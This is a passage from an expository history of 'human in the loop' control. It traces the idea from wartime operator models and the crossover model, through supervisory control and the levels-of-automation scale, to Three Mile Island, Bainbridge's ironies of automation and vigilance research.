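# Keeping a human in control: how the meaning changed from process plants to LLM agents

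## The human as one part of a control loop, 1940s to 1960s

Human control of a machine means that a person can direct, correct or stop what the machine does. The best-known name for this is "human in the loop". The phrase comes from control engineering, the discipline of keeping a quantity (a temperature, a heading, the aim of a gun) at a desired value. It has since spread to weapons policy, data protection law and the safety rules for LLM agents, which are large language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account.

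Anyone who promises human control has to settle what the human must know, when the human can intervene, and what counts as control. The engineers of the 1940s and 1950s had unusually exact answers, partly because their problem was much narrower than the ones later users of the phrase had in mind. They wanted a gun with a human operator to follow an aircraft.

### How a control loop works

An operator who has to hold a vessel of water at 55 degrees Celsius reads the thermometer, compares the reading with 55, adjusts the heater, and reads the thermometer again to see the effect. This cycle is a control loop, and the difference between the reading and the target is the error. An operator who keeps correcting the latest error is working closed-loop. In open-loop control, the operator remembers which heater setting gave 55 degrees last week, sets the dial there and leaves it. The current reading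 has no influence on the action, so the method works only as well as the operator's memory, and only while nothing new, such as colder water from the mains, disturbs the vessel.

*The Interaction Between Human and Automatic Control* (Attwood, 1969) describes almost exactly this task. Attwood worked for a British paper company and had built a rig in which tap water ran through an electrically heated kettle, then down 18 feet of insulated copper pipe into a stirred vessel with a thermometer. Because of the pipe, a change at the heater took about two minutes to reach the thermometer, and the vessel then warmed gradually over the next ten minutes or more. Subjects had to move the temperature from, for example, 40 to 55 degrees. One of the better subjects made wild adjustments throughout the first trial and never got the temperature to settle. On the second trial, the same subject took 70 minutes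 to settle it.

The trouble comes from the loop's gain and delay. Gain is the size of the correction the operator makes for a given error, and delay is the time before a correction shows up in the reading. Say the water is five degrees too cold. The operator turns up the heater, sees nothing happen for two minutes, concludes that the change was too small and turns it up again. When the heat arrives, the water gets far too hot, and the operator makes the same mistake in the other direction. If the gain is low, the swings die away and the loop is stable, though slow. With enough gain and delay, each swing is bigger than the last, and the loop is unstable.

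Attwood had seen this happen in a mill. Just after a shift change at ten in the evening, a machineman preparing for a lighter grade of paper closed the valve that controls the paper's weight. He learned the weight only when a finished reel came off the machine, about every half-hour, and he corrected the valve after most reels. The weight and the valve setting swung back and forth until about four in the morning, when the valve ended up where he had first set it.

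### The operator as a component

Simple automatic regulators were in widespread use by the end of the nineteenth century, according to *Development of the PID controller* (Bennett, 1993), a history of the standard industrial controller. The idea of treating a person as a similar part of a control loop came later, during the Second World War. Before the war, aeronautical researchers had thought this close to hopeless because pilots change their methods to suit each aircraft, so a law that described a pilot's behavior in one aircraft would fail in the next.

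*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a review for NATO's aerospace research group, describes how the war overcame this pessimism. Many weapons suddenly needed an operator to work, and designers needed numbers to describe what the operator did. Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in England, studied gunners steering a power-driven gun. He hoped to find a roughly linear relation between the error a gunner saw and the movement he made in response, so that twice the error produced about twice the movement. If he did, engineers could apply the theory they already had for automatic gun-followers to human gunners.

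Such a relation gives the person a transfer function, a formula that turns any input into the corresponding output. With a transfer function for every part of a loop, an engineer can calculate before anyone builds the loop whether it will be stable.

At the US Naval Research Laboratory, the engineer Henry Birmingham and the psychologist Franklin Taylor turned this into advice for designers. In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* (1954), they observed that the simpler a person's task, the more precise and less variable the response, at least over short periods. They concluded that engineers should design the machinery so that the operator need act only as a simple amplifier, moving the control in proportion to the error. The machinery should do the harder work, such as judging how fast the error is growing and allowing for it.

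An operator who adapts can rescue a badly designed system, which Birmingham and Taylor called "a great boon" to the designer. But adaptation also meant that a formula measured on one machine would be invalid for another, and on balance they wanted operators to adapt less. Later writers remembered their line that man, mathematically speaking, "is best when doing least", which Umbers (1976) quotes in *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems*.

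This is what "human in the loop" first meant. The earliest printed use found so far is in a 1958 issue of the *Report of Naval Progress*, which the same Naval Research Laboratory prepared. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, found it when their AI ethics team looked into the term's meaning and origin after hearing technology developers and industrial partners use it loosely. They think engineers had probably been saying something like it since the mid-1940s. The phrase located a person in a block diagram but gave that person no special status, and Birmingham and Taylor would have put a mechanism in the same box wherever that was feasible.

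In 1963 Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo programme, listed the opposite phrase, "man out of the loop", among the "catch phrases" of the day. He thought the argument often came down to semantics, and preferred to compare what a man does best with what the automatic system does best.

### The crossover model

Researchers still had to answer the pre-war objection that there is nothing to model if people change their behaviour with every machine. They did so with experiments in which a subject watched a screen that showed only the error and moved a stiff stick to cancel it, while a computer simulated the vehicle. McRuer and Krendel describe a set of these experiments, most of them with one highly trained instructor pilot.

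When the position of the stick set the vehicle's rate of movement, the pilot's output looked like a scaled copy of the error delayed by 0.14 seconds, as in Birmingham and Taylor's simple amplifier. When the stick set the vehicle's acceleration, the pilot also had to respond to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds. With a mildly unstable vehicle, which needed constant attention, the delay fell to 0.07 seconds. The estimates came from sliding one trace over another by eye, so the second decimal place is not very reliable. But the increase from 0.14 to 0.43 seconds is large, and it supports the 1954 advice, since the extra mental arithmetic slowed the pilot.

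The pilot's own transfer function was different in each case. The product of the pilot's and the vehicle's was nearly the same:

$$Y_p(j\omega)\,Y_c(j\omega) \approx \frac{\omega_c\,e^{-j\omega\tau}}{j\omega}$$

Here $Y_p$ stands for the pilot, $Y_c$ for the vehicle, $\omega$ for the frequency of a signal going round the loop and $\tau$ for the effective delay. Together, the pilot and vehicle behave like an integrator (its output keeps growing as long as there is an error) with a delay. The crossover frequency, $\omega_c$, is the frequency at which the gain around the loop falls to one. The loop corrects errors that vary more slowly than this and does little about faster ones. A pilot who responds more strongly to each error raises the crossover frequency.

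This is the crossover model, and it answered the objection by modeling the person and the controlled system together. People adapt to whatever they are controlling in a way that keeps the combination about constant. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, credits McRuer and colleagues with this insight in 1965, and adds that the most elaborate models of the period could predict a human response with 95% accuracy.

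The model also shows exactly how much delay a loop can stand. Feedback works because the correction opposes the error. If the correction arrives half a cycle late, which is 180 degrees in the language of waves, it pushes the same way as the error and feeds it. An integrator uses up 90 of those degrees at every frequency. The delay uses up more, in proportion to frequency. What is left at the crossover frequency is the phase margin:

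$$\text{phase margin} = 90^\circ - \omega_c\tau \quad (\text{with } \omega_c\tau \text{ converted from radians to degrees})$$

If the crossover frequency is 4 radians per second and the delay is 0.25 seconds, their product is 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. This leaves a margin of 33 degrees, so the loop is stable, with some tendency to oscillate. If the delay grows to 0.5 seconds, the product is 2 radians, or about 115 degrees, and the margin falls to −25 degrees. Each correction then adds to the swing it should have cancelled, and the oscillation grows until something breaks or the operator eases off. At 4 radians per second, the loop becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 0.39 seconds, so the pilot with the 0.43-second delay could not have kept it stable.

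An operator who keeps the gain low from the start tracks the target less accurately. McRuer and Krendel derive a rule of thumb for a target that moves unpredictably, with frequencies up to $\omega_i$. The mean-square error, as a fraction of the target's mean-square movement, is about one third of $(\omega_i/\omega_c)^2$, where $\omega_c$ is the crossover frequency. For a target that moves at up to 1 radian per second, a crossover frequency of 4 leaves an error of about 2%, and halving the crossover frequency raises the error to about 8%. A good operator therefore raises the gain towards the limit that the delay sets, but keeps some margin.

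All this holds for a practised person who gives full attention to one quantity. Even then, the operator's output contains a random part that the formula leaves out, which McRuer and Krendel call the remnant. *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller* (Gaines, 1969) sets out the evidence that human control is sometimes nonlinear and discontinuous. The linear model was still good enough for design work when the task was a pilot holding an aircraft steady in gusts.

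The pilot had to know the present error and have a feel for the vehicle, which came with practice. The pilot intervened constantly because most of the simulated vehicles would not stay steady on their own. Control meant that the loop was stable and the error small. McRuer and Krendel wrote of the pilot that "in every sense he is in control", which was true within their subject, but that subject did not include whether the pilot agreed with the target. They also saw that a person who spends effort compensating for an awkward machine has less left for coping with the unexpected, a point that is relevant to later developments.

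### Operators who look ahead

Gunners and pilots control things that respond in seconds or less. A paper machine takes about three minutes to start responding to a change in valve setting, and perhaps twenty more to settle. Attwood doubted that any single transfer function could describe the machine's operator.

In the best-known early study of such slow systems, Crossman and Cooke (1962) had people control the temperature of a water bath. Umbers, whose thesis reviews this literature, reports that the subjects used the bath's past behaviour as well as its present reading, and so combined open-loop and closed-loop control. When Cooke later had subjects talk through the same task, they made many more statements about the future than about the past. In a similar experiment with an air mixer, people at first followed the temperature closely and overshot in both directions. With practice, they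 closed the valve, waited, opened it fully, waited again and made one slight correction, a sequence that a simple amplifier would not produce.

Attwood found that people controlled a slow plant worse when they could intervene at any moment. A new group of subjects could adjust the heater only once every five minutes. Most of them brought the temperature under control on the first trial, and by the third they were doing considerably better than the subjects who could adjust it whenever they liked. A chart recorder showing the recent trend helped even more. With it, a good proportion of subjects moved the dial to the correct setting and waited. Attwood published sample traces but no statistics, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Even so, the result contrasts with the tracking experiments, where the operator hardly stopped moving.

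Leaving a machine alone could even be a sign of skill. When Attwood presented the trace from the paper mill, an audience member defended the man on the earlier shift, who had not touched the valve for three hours while the paper ran slightly heavy. The audience member suggested that the man had learned how unreliable his readings were and knew that adjusting the valve would only make things worse.

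Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, studied in more detail what such operators think about. The task was to share electricity among five steel-making furnaces, each at a different stage of a five-hour cycle, without exceeding a fixed allowance in any half-hour. Operators made only nine or ten control actions an hour, far too few to infer their reasoning from. So Bainbridge had experienced operators and university students think aloud while running a simulated melting shop, then sorted the transcripts phrase by phrase.

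The experienced operators spent much of their time predicting. They kept in mind the next event that would change the power demand and the action they would take when one was needed. This let them leave some errors uncorrected. If the furnaces were using too much power but one of them would soon reach a stage that used none, cutting the supply would have reduced steel output unnecessarily. Beginners cut it anyway, because they worked entirely by feedback at first and learned only slowly to take coming events into account.

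These findings call for caution because Bainbridge had to assume that what people say reflects what they think, and because the experts and beginners differed in what they said but little in their measured control behaviour. Prediction could also fail when an operator planned an action for a coming event, missed a later change that made the action unnecessary, and carried it out anyway.

Operators presumably need to understand the plant to predict its behaviour, but experiments gave conflicting results on what kind of understanding helps. In both the water-bath and the air-mixer studies, a scientific explanation of the apparatus brought no improvement, and the informed group in the water-bath study did markedly worse than the uninformed one. Attwood, however, found that lectures based on the heated-water experiments helped papermakers a good deal. The machinemen had all known that there was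 a delay but not what kind, and when they saw only half the expected change in weight, they concluded that they had set the valve wrongly. Umbers suggests that the findings can be reconciled if operators benefit from knowing how the plant responds over time and may not need to know the physics behind it. That seems right, though it rests on a handful of small studies.

Bainbridge's paper appeared in *The Human Operator in Process Control*, a collection that Edwards and Lees edited in 1974. The year before, Edwards and Lees had surveyed the use of computers in the process industries and found several functions that were hard to automate and that operators performed well. Designers who had looked forward to the unmanned plant, with some encouragement from Birmingham and Taylor, were finding that they still needed operators. For these operators, control meant meeting a target over half an hour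 or a whole production run. They acted rarely, and most of what they needed to know was about the future.

### Two senses from the start

Anderson and Fort looked for a progression in the meaning of "human in the loop", such as from the gunner as component to the plant operator, the supervisor and eventually the person who approves an AI system's decisions, but did not find one. They searched by hand, mainly in the Internet Archive and then in Google Scholar, for combinations of the words in each term, and noted what the human was doing in each text. These are some of the meanings they list, with the years of the publications in which they found them.

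| Year | Phrase | What the human was |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | in the loop | a component, to simplify and replace where possible |
| 1954, 1963 | in the loop | a monitor of the control system |
| 1963 | out of the loop | absent, in a general way, from the control system |
| 1976 | in the loop | a component, as in 1954 |
| 1988 | in the loop | a participant in a real-time simulation |
| 1993 | in the loop | anyone involved in any way with a computer system |
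| 1993 | in the loop | the trainer of a machine-learning algorithm |
| 2000 | on the loop | an unpredictable component that the system must compensate for |
| 2008 | out of the loop | a person whom automation has displaced but who can take back control |
| 2011 | on the loop | a monitor of automated planning |
| 2012 | on the loop | an active guide of automated planning |
| 2019 | in the loop | someone able to intervene in every decision cycle |

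The meanings appeared in close to random order. The original sense, a human as one part of a control loop, returned in 1976, after the phrase had already been used for a human who monitors. "On the loop" also first described a human component, much like the gunner. Engineers still use the oldest meaning. *Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking*, a later paper on piloting, uses "human-in-the-loop" for an operator who adds a varying time delay. Anderson and Fort also found that almost nobody objected to anyone else's usage. People in different fields seem to have applied the phrase to whatever they were doing.

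A hand search like this will miss some sources, so any of the dates could turn out to be earlier. An earlier date for one meaning would not make the simple account correct, because the other meanings would still appear in the same years.

Anderson and Fort's other finding, that "in the loop" came to cover two different jobs, is more important for what followed. Birmingham and Taylor had already described both jobs. A person could be a component, with a transfer function, or could monitor the machine for safety. Birmingham and Taylor kept the two separate and used "in the loop" only for the component, according to Anderson and Fort, although their own table dates both senses to 1954. By 1963, when the term had spread to more complex computer systems, it could also mean the monitor, even though the loop could run without a monitor and could not close without the human component.

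In 1974 Bainbridge wrote that analogue controllers and digital computers now ran many complex processes, and that manual control might be becoming a craft skill of academic interest. Plants still kept operators to monitor the automatic control and to deal with situations that nobody had programmed for. Sheridan and others came to call this monitor's job supervisory control. The people doing it were losing the daily practice from which the furnace controllers had learned to predict.

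## The human as supervisor of an automatic machine, 1963 to 1984

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a computer closes the control loop while a person sets goals, watches, and occasionally intervenes or reprograms the machine. The name and most of the early theory came from research on mechanical arms working far from their operators, at distances that physically limited continuous human control.

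The limit is clearest when the machine is on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way, so an operator on Earth sees the result of each movement 2.6 seconds late. In the crossover model, a loop with that much delay has no phase margin left once its crossover frequency reaches 0.6 radians per second, even if the operator reacts instantly. It can correct only errors that take more than about ten seconds to complete a cycle. An operator who steers a mechanical hand this way has to move it very slowly, or it will oscillate. In work for NASA at Stanford, reported in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, Adams (1961) ran tracking tasks with a transmission lag in the loop. At MIT, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell studied what people do when they have to pick something up.

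### Moving and waiting

*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) described an experiment in which people used a simple remote hand to grasp a small block. The hand could slide in two directions and close its jaws, with a transmission delay of zero, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reported further experiments in which most operators adopted the same method without prompting. They made a move, stopped, waited one full delay to see where the hand had ended up, and made the next move.

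Each of these moves is open-loop, and the loop closes only during the pauses. This keeps the hand stable however long the delay, since the operator never corrects an error that an earlier correction is already removing. The price is time, and because people kept to the method so consistently, Ferrell could predict the price from trials without any delay:

$$T \approx T_0 + N\,t_d$$

Here $T_0$ is the time the job takes without delay, $N$ is the number of waits and $t_d$ is the round-trip delay. (The full formula includes a small allowance for reaction time.) Suppose a job on the Moon would take ten seconds without delay and requires 20 waits. With a round-trip delay of 2.6 seconds, the waits add 20 × 2.6 = 52 seconds, so the job takes about a minute. Relay satellites raised the round trip to five or six seconds in the Apollo years, and with that delay the same job takes around two minutes.

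Ferrell found that the number of waits rose with the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to be covered to the error allowed at the end. Suppose each blind move removes three quarters of the remaining distance. A hand that starts 64 centimetres away is within one centimetre after three moves, and needs a fourth to get within a quarter of a centimetre.

Ferrell's hand was rudimentary, so Black, one of Sheridan's students, used a manipulator that copied the operator's arm and hand in all six directions of movement (*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, 1970). To delay the picture by 3.5 seconds, Black ran one videotape at 7.5 inches a second through two recorders whose heads were 26.25 inches apart. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and lowered a plate over a peg. Completion time again rose in a nearly straight line with the number of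 waits, and the delay made the jobs take about ten times as long. Variations in clearance made little difference without the delay but a large difference with it, because most of the extra time went on the final positioning.

With three subjects, the exact factor of ten means little, and Black called it a coincidence of the delay chosen. The straight-line relationship is better supported because it held across different tasks, tolerances and machines. Black also saw operators accidentally force the hand against an immovable object and waste several moves and waits before they found out. Patience cannot solve this problem, because the operator learns of the collision only after it has happened.

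One remedy was to keep the person steering and improve the display. Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, had thirty subjects drive a vehicle through a 2.6-second delay using a predictor, which displayed where the vehicle should be by now. Sheridan's laboratory later drew a stick-figure arm over the delayed video for the same purpose, which let operators go further before each stop. A predictor works as long as the computer's model of the scene is right, so it would not have warned Black's operators about an obstacle missing from the model.

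### A computer at the far end

Ferrell and Sheridan proposed a different answer in 1967, in which a person directs a computer at the remote site that makes limited decisions using its own sensors. If the operator can send the whole ten-second job as one command, and the machine is as quick as a person at the workbench, the command takes 1.3 seconds to go out, the job takes ten, and the last picture takes 1.3 to come back, for a total of 12.6 seconds with only one wait. Sheridan recalls in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the idea had advantages even without a delay. A hand that is about to drop or hit something has to react faster than a distant person can.

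Supervisory control got its fullest early treatment in work for the US Navy. Undersea work was killing divers, and many of the jobs differed each time, which ruled out fixed automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed what a person and a computer could each contribute. It saw no prospect of a fully autonomous robot for such work, because nobody yet knew how to build one. Sheridan and Verplank's group defined supervisory control as a hierarchy with a device at the bottom that has sensors, actuators and a computer. The device can decide and act for itself over short periods and under restricted conditions. It is "remotely monitored and intermittently operated directly or reprogrammed by a person".

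By the early 1980s aircraft, power stations and factories had similar arrangements, and the US National Research Council brought nine experts together for two days in Florida to discuss them. The resulting report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), dropped the requirement that the machine be remote. Under its strict definition, people set initial conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer closes a loop through the outside world. Its broader definition also includes a computer that expands a person's command into detailed actions without checking the results, or that condenses raw data into a display.

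The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that a human supervisor who sees and acts only through the computer may not know whether the computer is checking its own work.

### Teaching a mechanical arm to remove a nut

SUPERMAN, a manipulator system that T. L. Brooks developed at MIT in the late 1970s, shows what the supervisor's job involved. Its operator could move the arm directly, with a master arm that the remote "slave" arm copied, or with switches that set its speed. The operator could also teach it a routine by moving it to a position and pressing a button to record the point. To have it take a nut off a bolt, the operator entered roughly this program:

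1. Treat all the recorded positions as relative to where the hand is at the start, so that the program works on any nut in any orientation.
2. Go to the nut and grip it with a set force.
3. Turn the hand 180 degrees.
4. Pull away from the bolt by a set distance.
5. If the arm meets more than a set resistance, the nut is still on, so move back, open the jaws and repeat from step 2.
6. Otherwise the nut is free, so finish.

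A second program carried the nut to a box and dropped it in. The box never moved, so the operator recorded those positions as fixed points. After joining the two programs, the operator could run the whole job with one button.

While the arm was working, the operator could take control in two ways. Pulling on the control stick or moving the speed switches took over immediately. Pressing STOP froze all action until the operator chose to continue or return to standby. Taking over by hand required a separate takeover state because the slave arm had moved during the program while the master arm stayed still, and this mismatch had to be corrected before anything else could happen.

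Sheridan and Hennessy divided this kind of work into five functions: planning, instructing (called teaching in other versions), monitoring, intervening and learning. With SUPERMAN, planning meant deciding which parts of the job to hand over, and instructing meant recording the program. Monitoring mattered because the program used a crude test for success, which was whether the arm met little resistance. The arm would also meet little resistance if the jaws slipped off the nut, and the program would then go through the motions of dropping the nut into the box. Someone watching would see this and intervene. Learning meant changing the program afterwards, for instance by inserting a line.

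These functions run at different speeds. The supervisor makes small adjustments with little delay while monitoring, goes back to instructing after an intervention, and revises plans only over longer periods. The MIT group's earlier account had four roles and left out learning.

The nut-removal task also shows the problem with the office analogy. While removing the nut, the arm tested the resistance and changed course in response. While moving to the box, it followed recorded points without checking that it was holding anything. The operator started both stages with one button press and could know about this difference only by knowing the program. According to Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, the operator should contribute to the unpredictable parts of a task and leave the well-defined parts to the machine. Dividing the work this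 way requires someone to know in advance which parts are unpredictable and which are well defined.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report is best known for a table that ranks ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. People usually see the shorter version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The wording below is condensed.

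| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the human need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
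| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it | The computer allows a restricted time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The computer acts, then always reports |
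| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if asked | The computer reports only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report | The computer decides whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | The computer decides everything and ignores the human |

If the operator does nothing, or has left the room, the machine waits indefinitely at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. In the later vocabulary of arms policy, level 5 has a human "in the loop" and level 6 has a human "on the loop". The roboticist Noel Sharkey would later adapt the scale to weapons.

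The 1978 definition of level 6 guarantees the operator "plenty of time" to veto an action. The 2000 definition changes this to "restricted time", so a veto period of half a second still qualifies. Suppose a machine on the Moon announces an action and then waits ten seconds before acting. The announcement and the stop command each take 1.3 seconds to arrive, which leaves the operator 7.4 seconds to notice, understand, decide and press the button. That may be plenty of time to deal with a slipping nut but far too little for an unfamiliar fault.

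Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a system might gather and sort information almost entirely by itself and still leave the choice to a person. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review, rates farm robots on the ten-point scale for the decision and action stages. The split matters most at level 5, because a person who approves an action may be relying on information that a highly automated earlier stage has filtered.

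### The dispute over the scale

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that a single scale hides how people and machines depend on each other. They start from an ambiguity in the word "autonomy", which can mean that a machine needs no help or that nobody directs it. A machine at level 6 might do every part of a task unaided and still act only on a person's initiative. Its level would make it about half autonomous, even though it is fully autonomous in the first sense and not autonomous at all in the second.

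They also do not accept that a higher number on the scale always means more power for the machine. A computer that finds options but leaves the choice to a person has still settled much of the decision if it filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were. Moving a machine up the scale, so that it selects an action without being asked, can also stop the person from seeing the alternatives.

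Johnson and colleagues went back to the original table, which ran to three pages and had separate columns for the human's and the computer's functions, with arrows between them. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", which later users forgot when they gave one number to a whole vehicle or a whole job. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that level 6 is supposed to give the human time to stop the machine, but the table contains no stop function. In their alternative, a designer lists what each party needs from the other at each step. To approve an action, for example, a person needs the computer's reasons and its confidence as well as the proposed action. This improves on the scale, which puts both well-informed and blind approvals at level 5.

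Sheridan claimed less for the levels than their users did. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular view that a system was either automated or not, and never meant to provide design guidance. In 2000 he remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The arrows in the original also address part of the complaint about dependence. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this and direct most of their criticism at the condensed list.

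People who want design guidance still disagree about the model. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying some parts of it and elaborating others can address some of the doubts about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether it predicts human performance in complex workplaces well enough to justify that use. The scale is still useful for tracing what people have meant by control, because it separates a machine that needs permission from one that acts unless someone objects, though it cannot show whether the person was in a position to give permission or object.

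### What the supervisor had to know

The supervisor needed to know the plant, as Bainbridge's furnace controllers did, and also the program running it. Sheridan and Hennessy accepted that this knowledge would be incomplete, because a supervisor could not be aware of everything happening in a complex system and might be unable to take it all in even with full access. They wanted displays that gave only the information a decision required, drew attention to failures and set out the likely results of the alternatives.

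Supervisors had to trust whatever they could not check. Sheridan and Hennessy stressed that people act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may not match how trustworthy it is. An operator who trusts the system too little spends so long checking it that doing the job by hand would be quicker. They cited a 1982 experiment in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer algorithm despite readily available evidence that they could do it faster and better themselves.

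The supervisor now left the machine to run and intervened only intermittently, to adjust a setting, stop a program or take manual control. Supervisors counted as in control because they could set the machine's goals and take over from it, even if they did neither for hours. Sheridan and Hennessy thought humans were still far better than any computer at handling nonroutine circumstances, so the takeovers would come when the situation was least familiar. They admitted that they were "neophytes" at designing such systems, and that government and industry were adopting them anyway.

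## What plant accidents and experiments showed about supervisors, 1979 to the 2000s

Sheridan and Hennessy were writing five years after a takeover of this kind had gone wrong. Before dawn on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so it still had to be kept covered with water.

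### A valve light at Three Mile Island

A relief valve opened to lower rising pressure in the cooling system, then stuck open when it should have closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, and that the operators took it as proof that the valve had closed. In control-loop terms, they mistook a record of a command for feedback about the valve's position.

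Emergency pumps came on automatically and began to replace the lost water. The operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They had learned to keep the water in one vessel, the pressuriser, at a set level, and they feared that the whole system was filling up. In fact the reactor was so short of water that much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the fuel was severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the flow.

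The control room made this hard to discover. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that even before the accident, the panel had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The printer that recorded the alarms ran more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Some key indicators were on the back of the panel. The instruments showed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but the operators had to work out that this combination meant the water was turning to steam.

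Other investigations put the Three Mile Island accident down to operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the operators had turned a small incident into a serious one, but thought this explained little. Their training had prepared them for normal running, and the written procedures could be read as telling them to do what they did. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. There were no serious consequences, because the reactor was at only 9% power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send out clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. The commission was convinced that such an accident "was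 eventually inevitable".

By the supervisory definition, the operators were in control throughout. But they misunderstood the reactor's condition when they took over, and they did more harm than if they had been unable to intervene.

Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, recalls that managers, designers and regulators called for plants without operators after the accident. Bainbridge, who had earlier studied the furnace controllers, gave the best-known explanation of why this would not work.

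### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often regarded operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they tried to replace them with automation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, and that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate. These are usually to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced.

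Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Operators first lose their fine control of gain and timing, so the process may start to oscillate. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore be a beginner again, who has to wait for feedback after each action. If the reading then looks odd, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or the last correction was a bad one. There probably is a fault, since the operator had to take over, so the task requires more skill than usual from someone who is out of practice.

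The operator also has to diagnose the fault, which takes knowledge of how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that people acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and recall it easily only if they use it often. Without practice, most of what they are taught in a classroom means little to them, and they soon forget it. Many of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 were former manual operators. Bainbridge worried that these plants, which seemed to run well enough, depended on skills that the next generation would never have.

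Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Predictions and plans like those the furnace controllers kept in mind take time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this and must make their first decisions with minimal information.

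The remaining task is monitoring. Bainbridge cited wartime research to argue that nobody, however motivated, can effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

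Bainbridge's final point was that the person monitoring the computer has "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, faster and more exactly. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge in a general way whether its decisions are acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what standard the person should use to judge them.

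This step is the most open to objection, since checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Anyone watching the SUPERMAN arm could see whether the nut had gone into the box without understanding the program. The argument is strongest for processes where the right behaviour is hard to recognise, such as a batch reaction whose temperature has to follow a particular curve. The earlier steps depend on failures being rare. Bainbridge accepted that a plant with frequent alarms gives its operators plenty of practice, and concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training.

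Bainbridge's paper contains little new data. Its argument takes up less than four pages and relies on other people's studies and some observations from industry. At one plant, for example, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The paper's predictions were specific enough for psychologists to test, and decades of experiments already supported one of them.

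### Watching a quiet display

In the Second World War, British airmen used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth built a dial with a pointer that moved one step every second and occasionally skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes. The subjects' only task was to report each skip, in sessions of up to two hours. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies review of research for tank crews, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more slowly for the rest of the session. A half-hour break restored it completely. Telling subjects that an aircraft had entered a danger zone and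 that they should expect more signals made no difference.

Many later experiments found the same decline, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. Its size suggests that Bainbridge overstated the point. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to a little over 50% in the other two. But these observers had about 30 signals an hour. People do worse when signals are rarer, and a plant operator may wait months for a serious fault.

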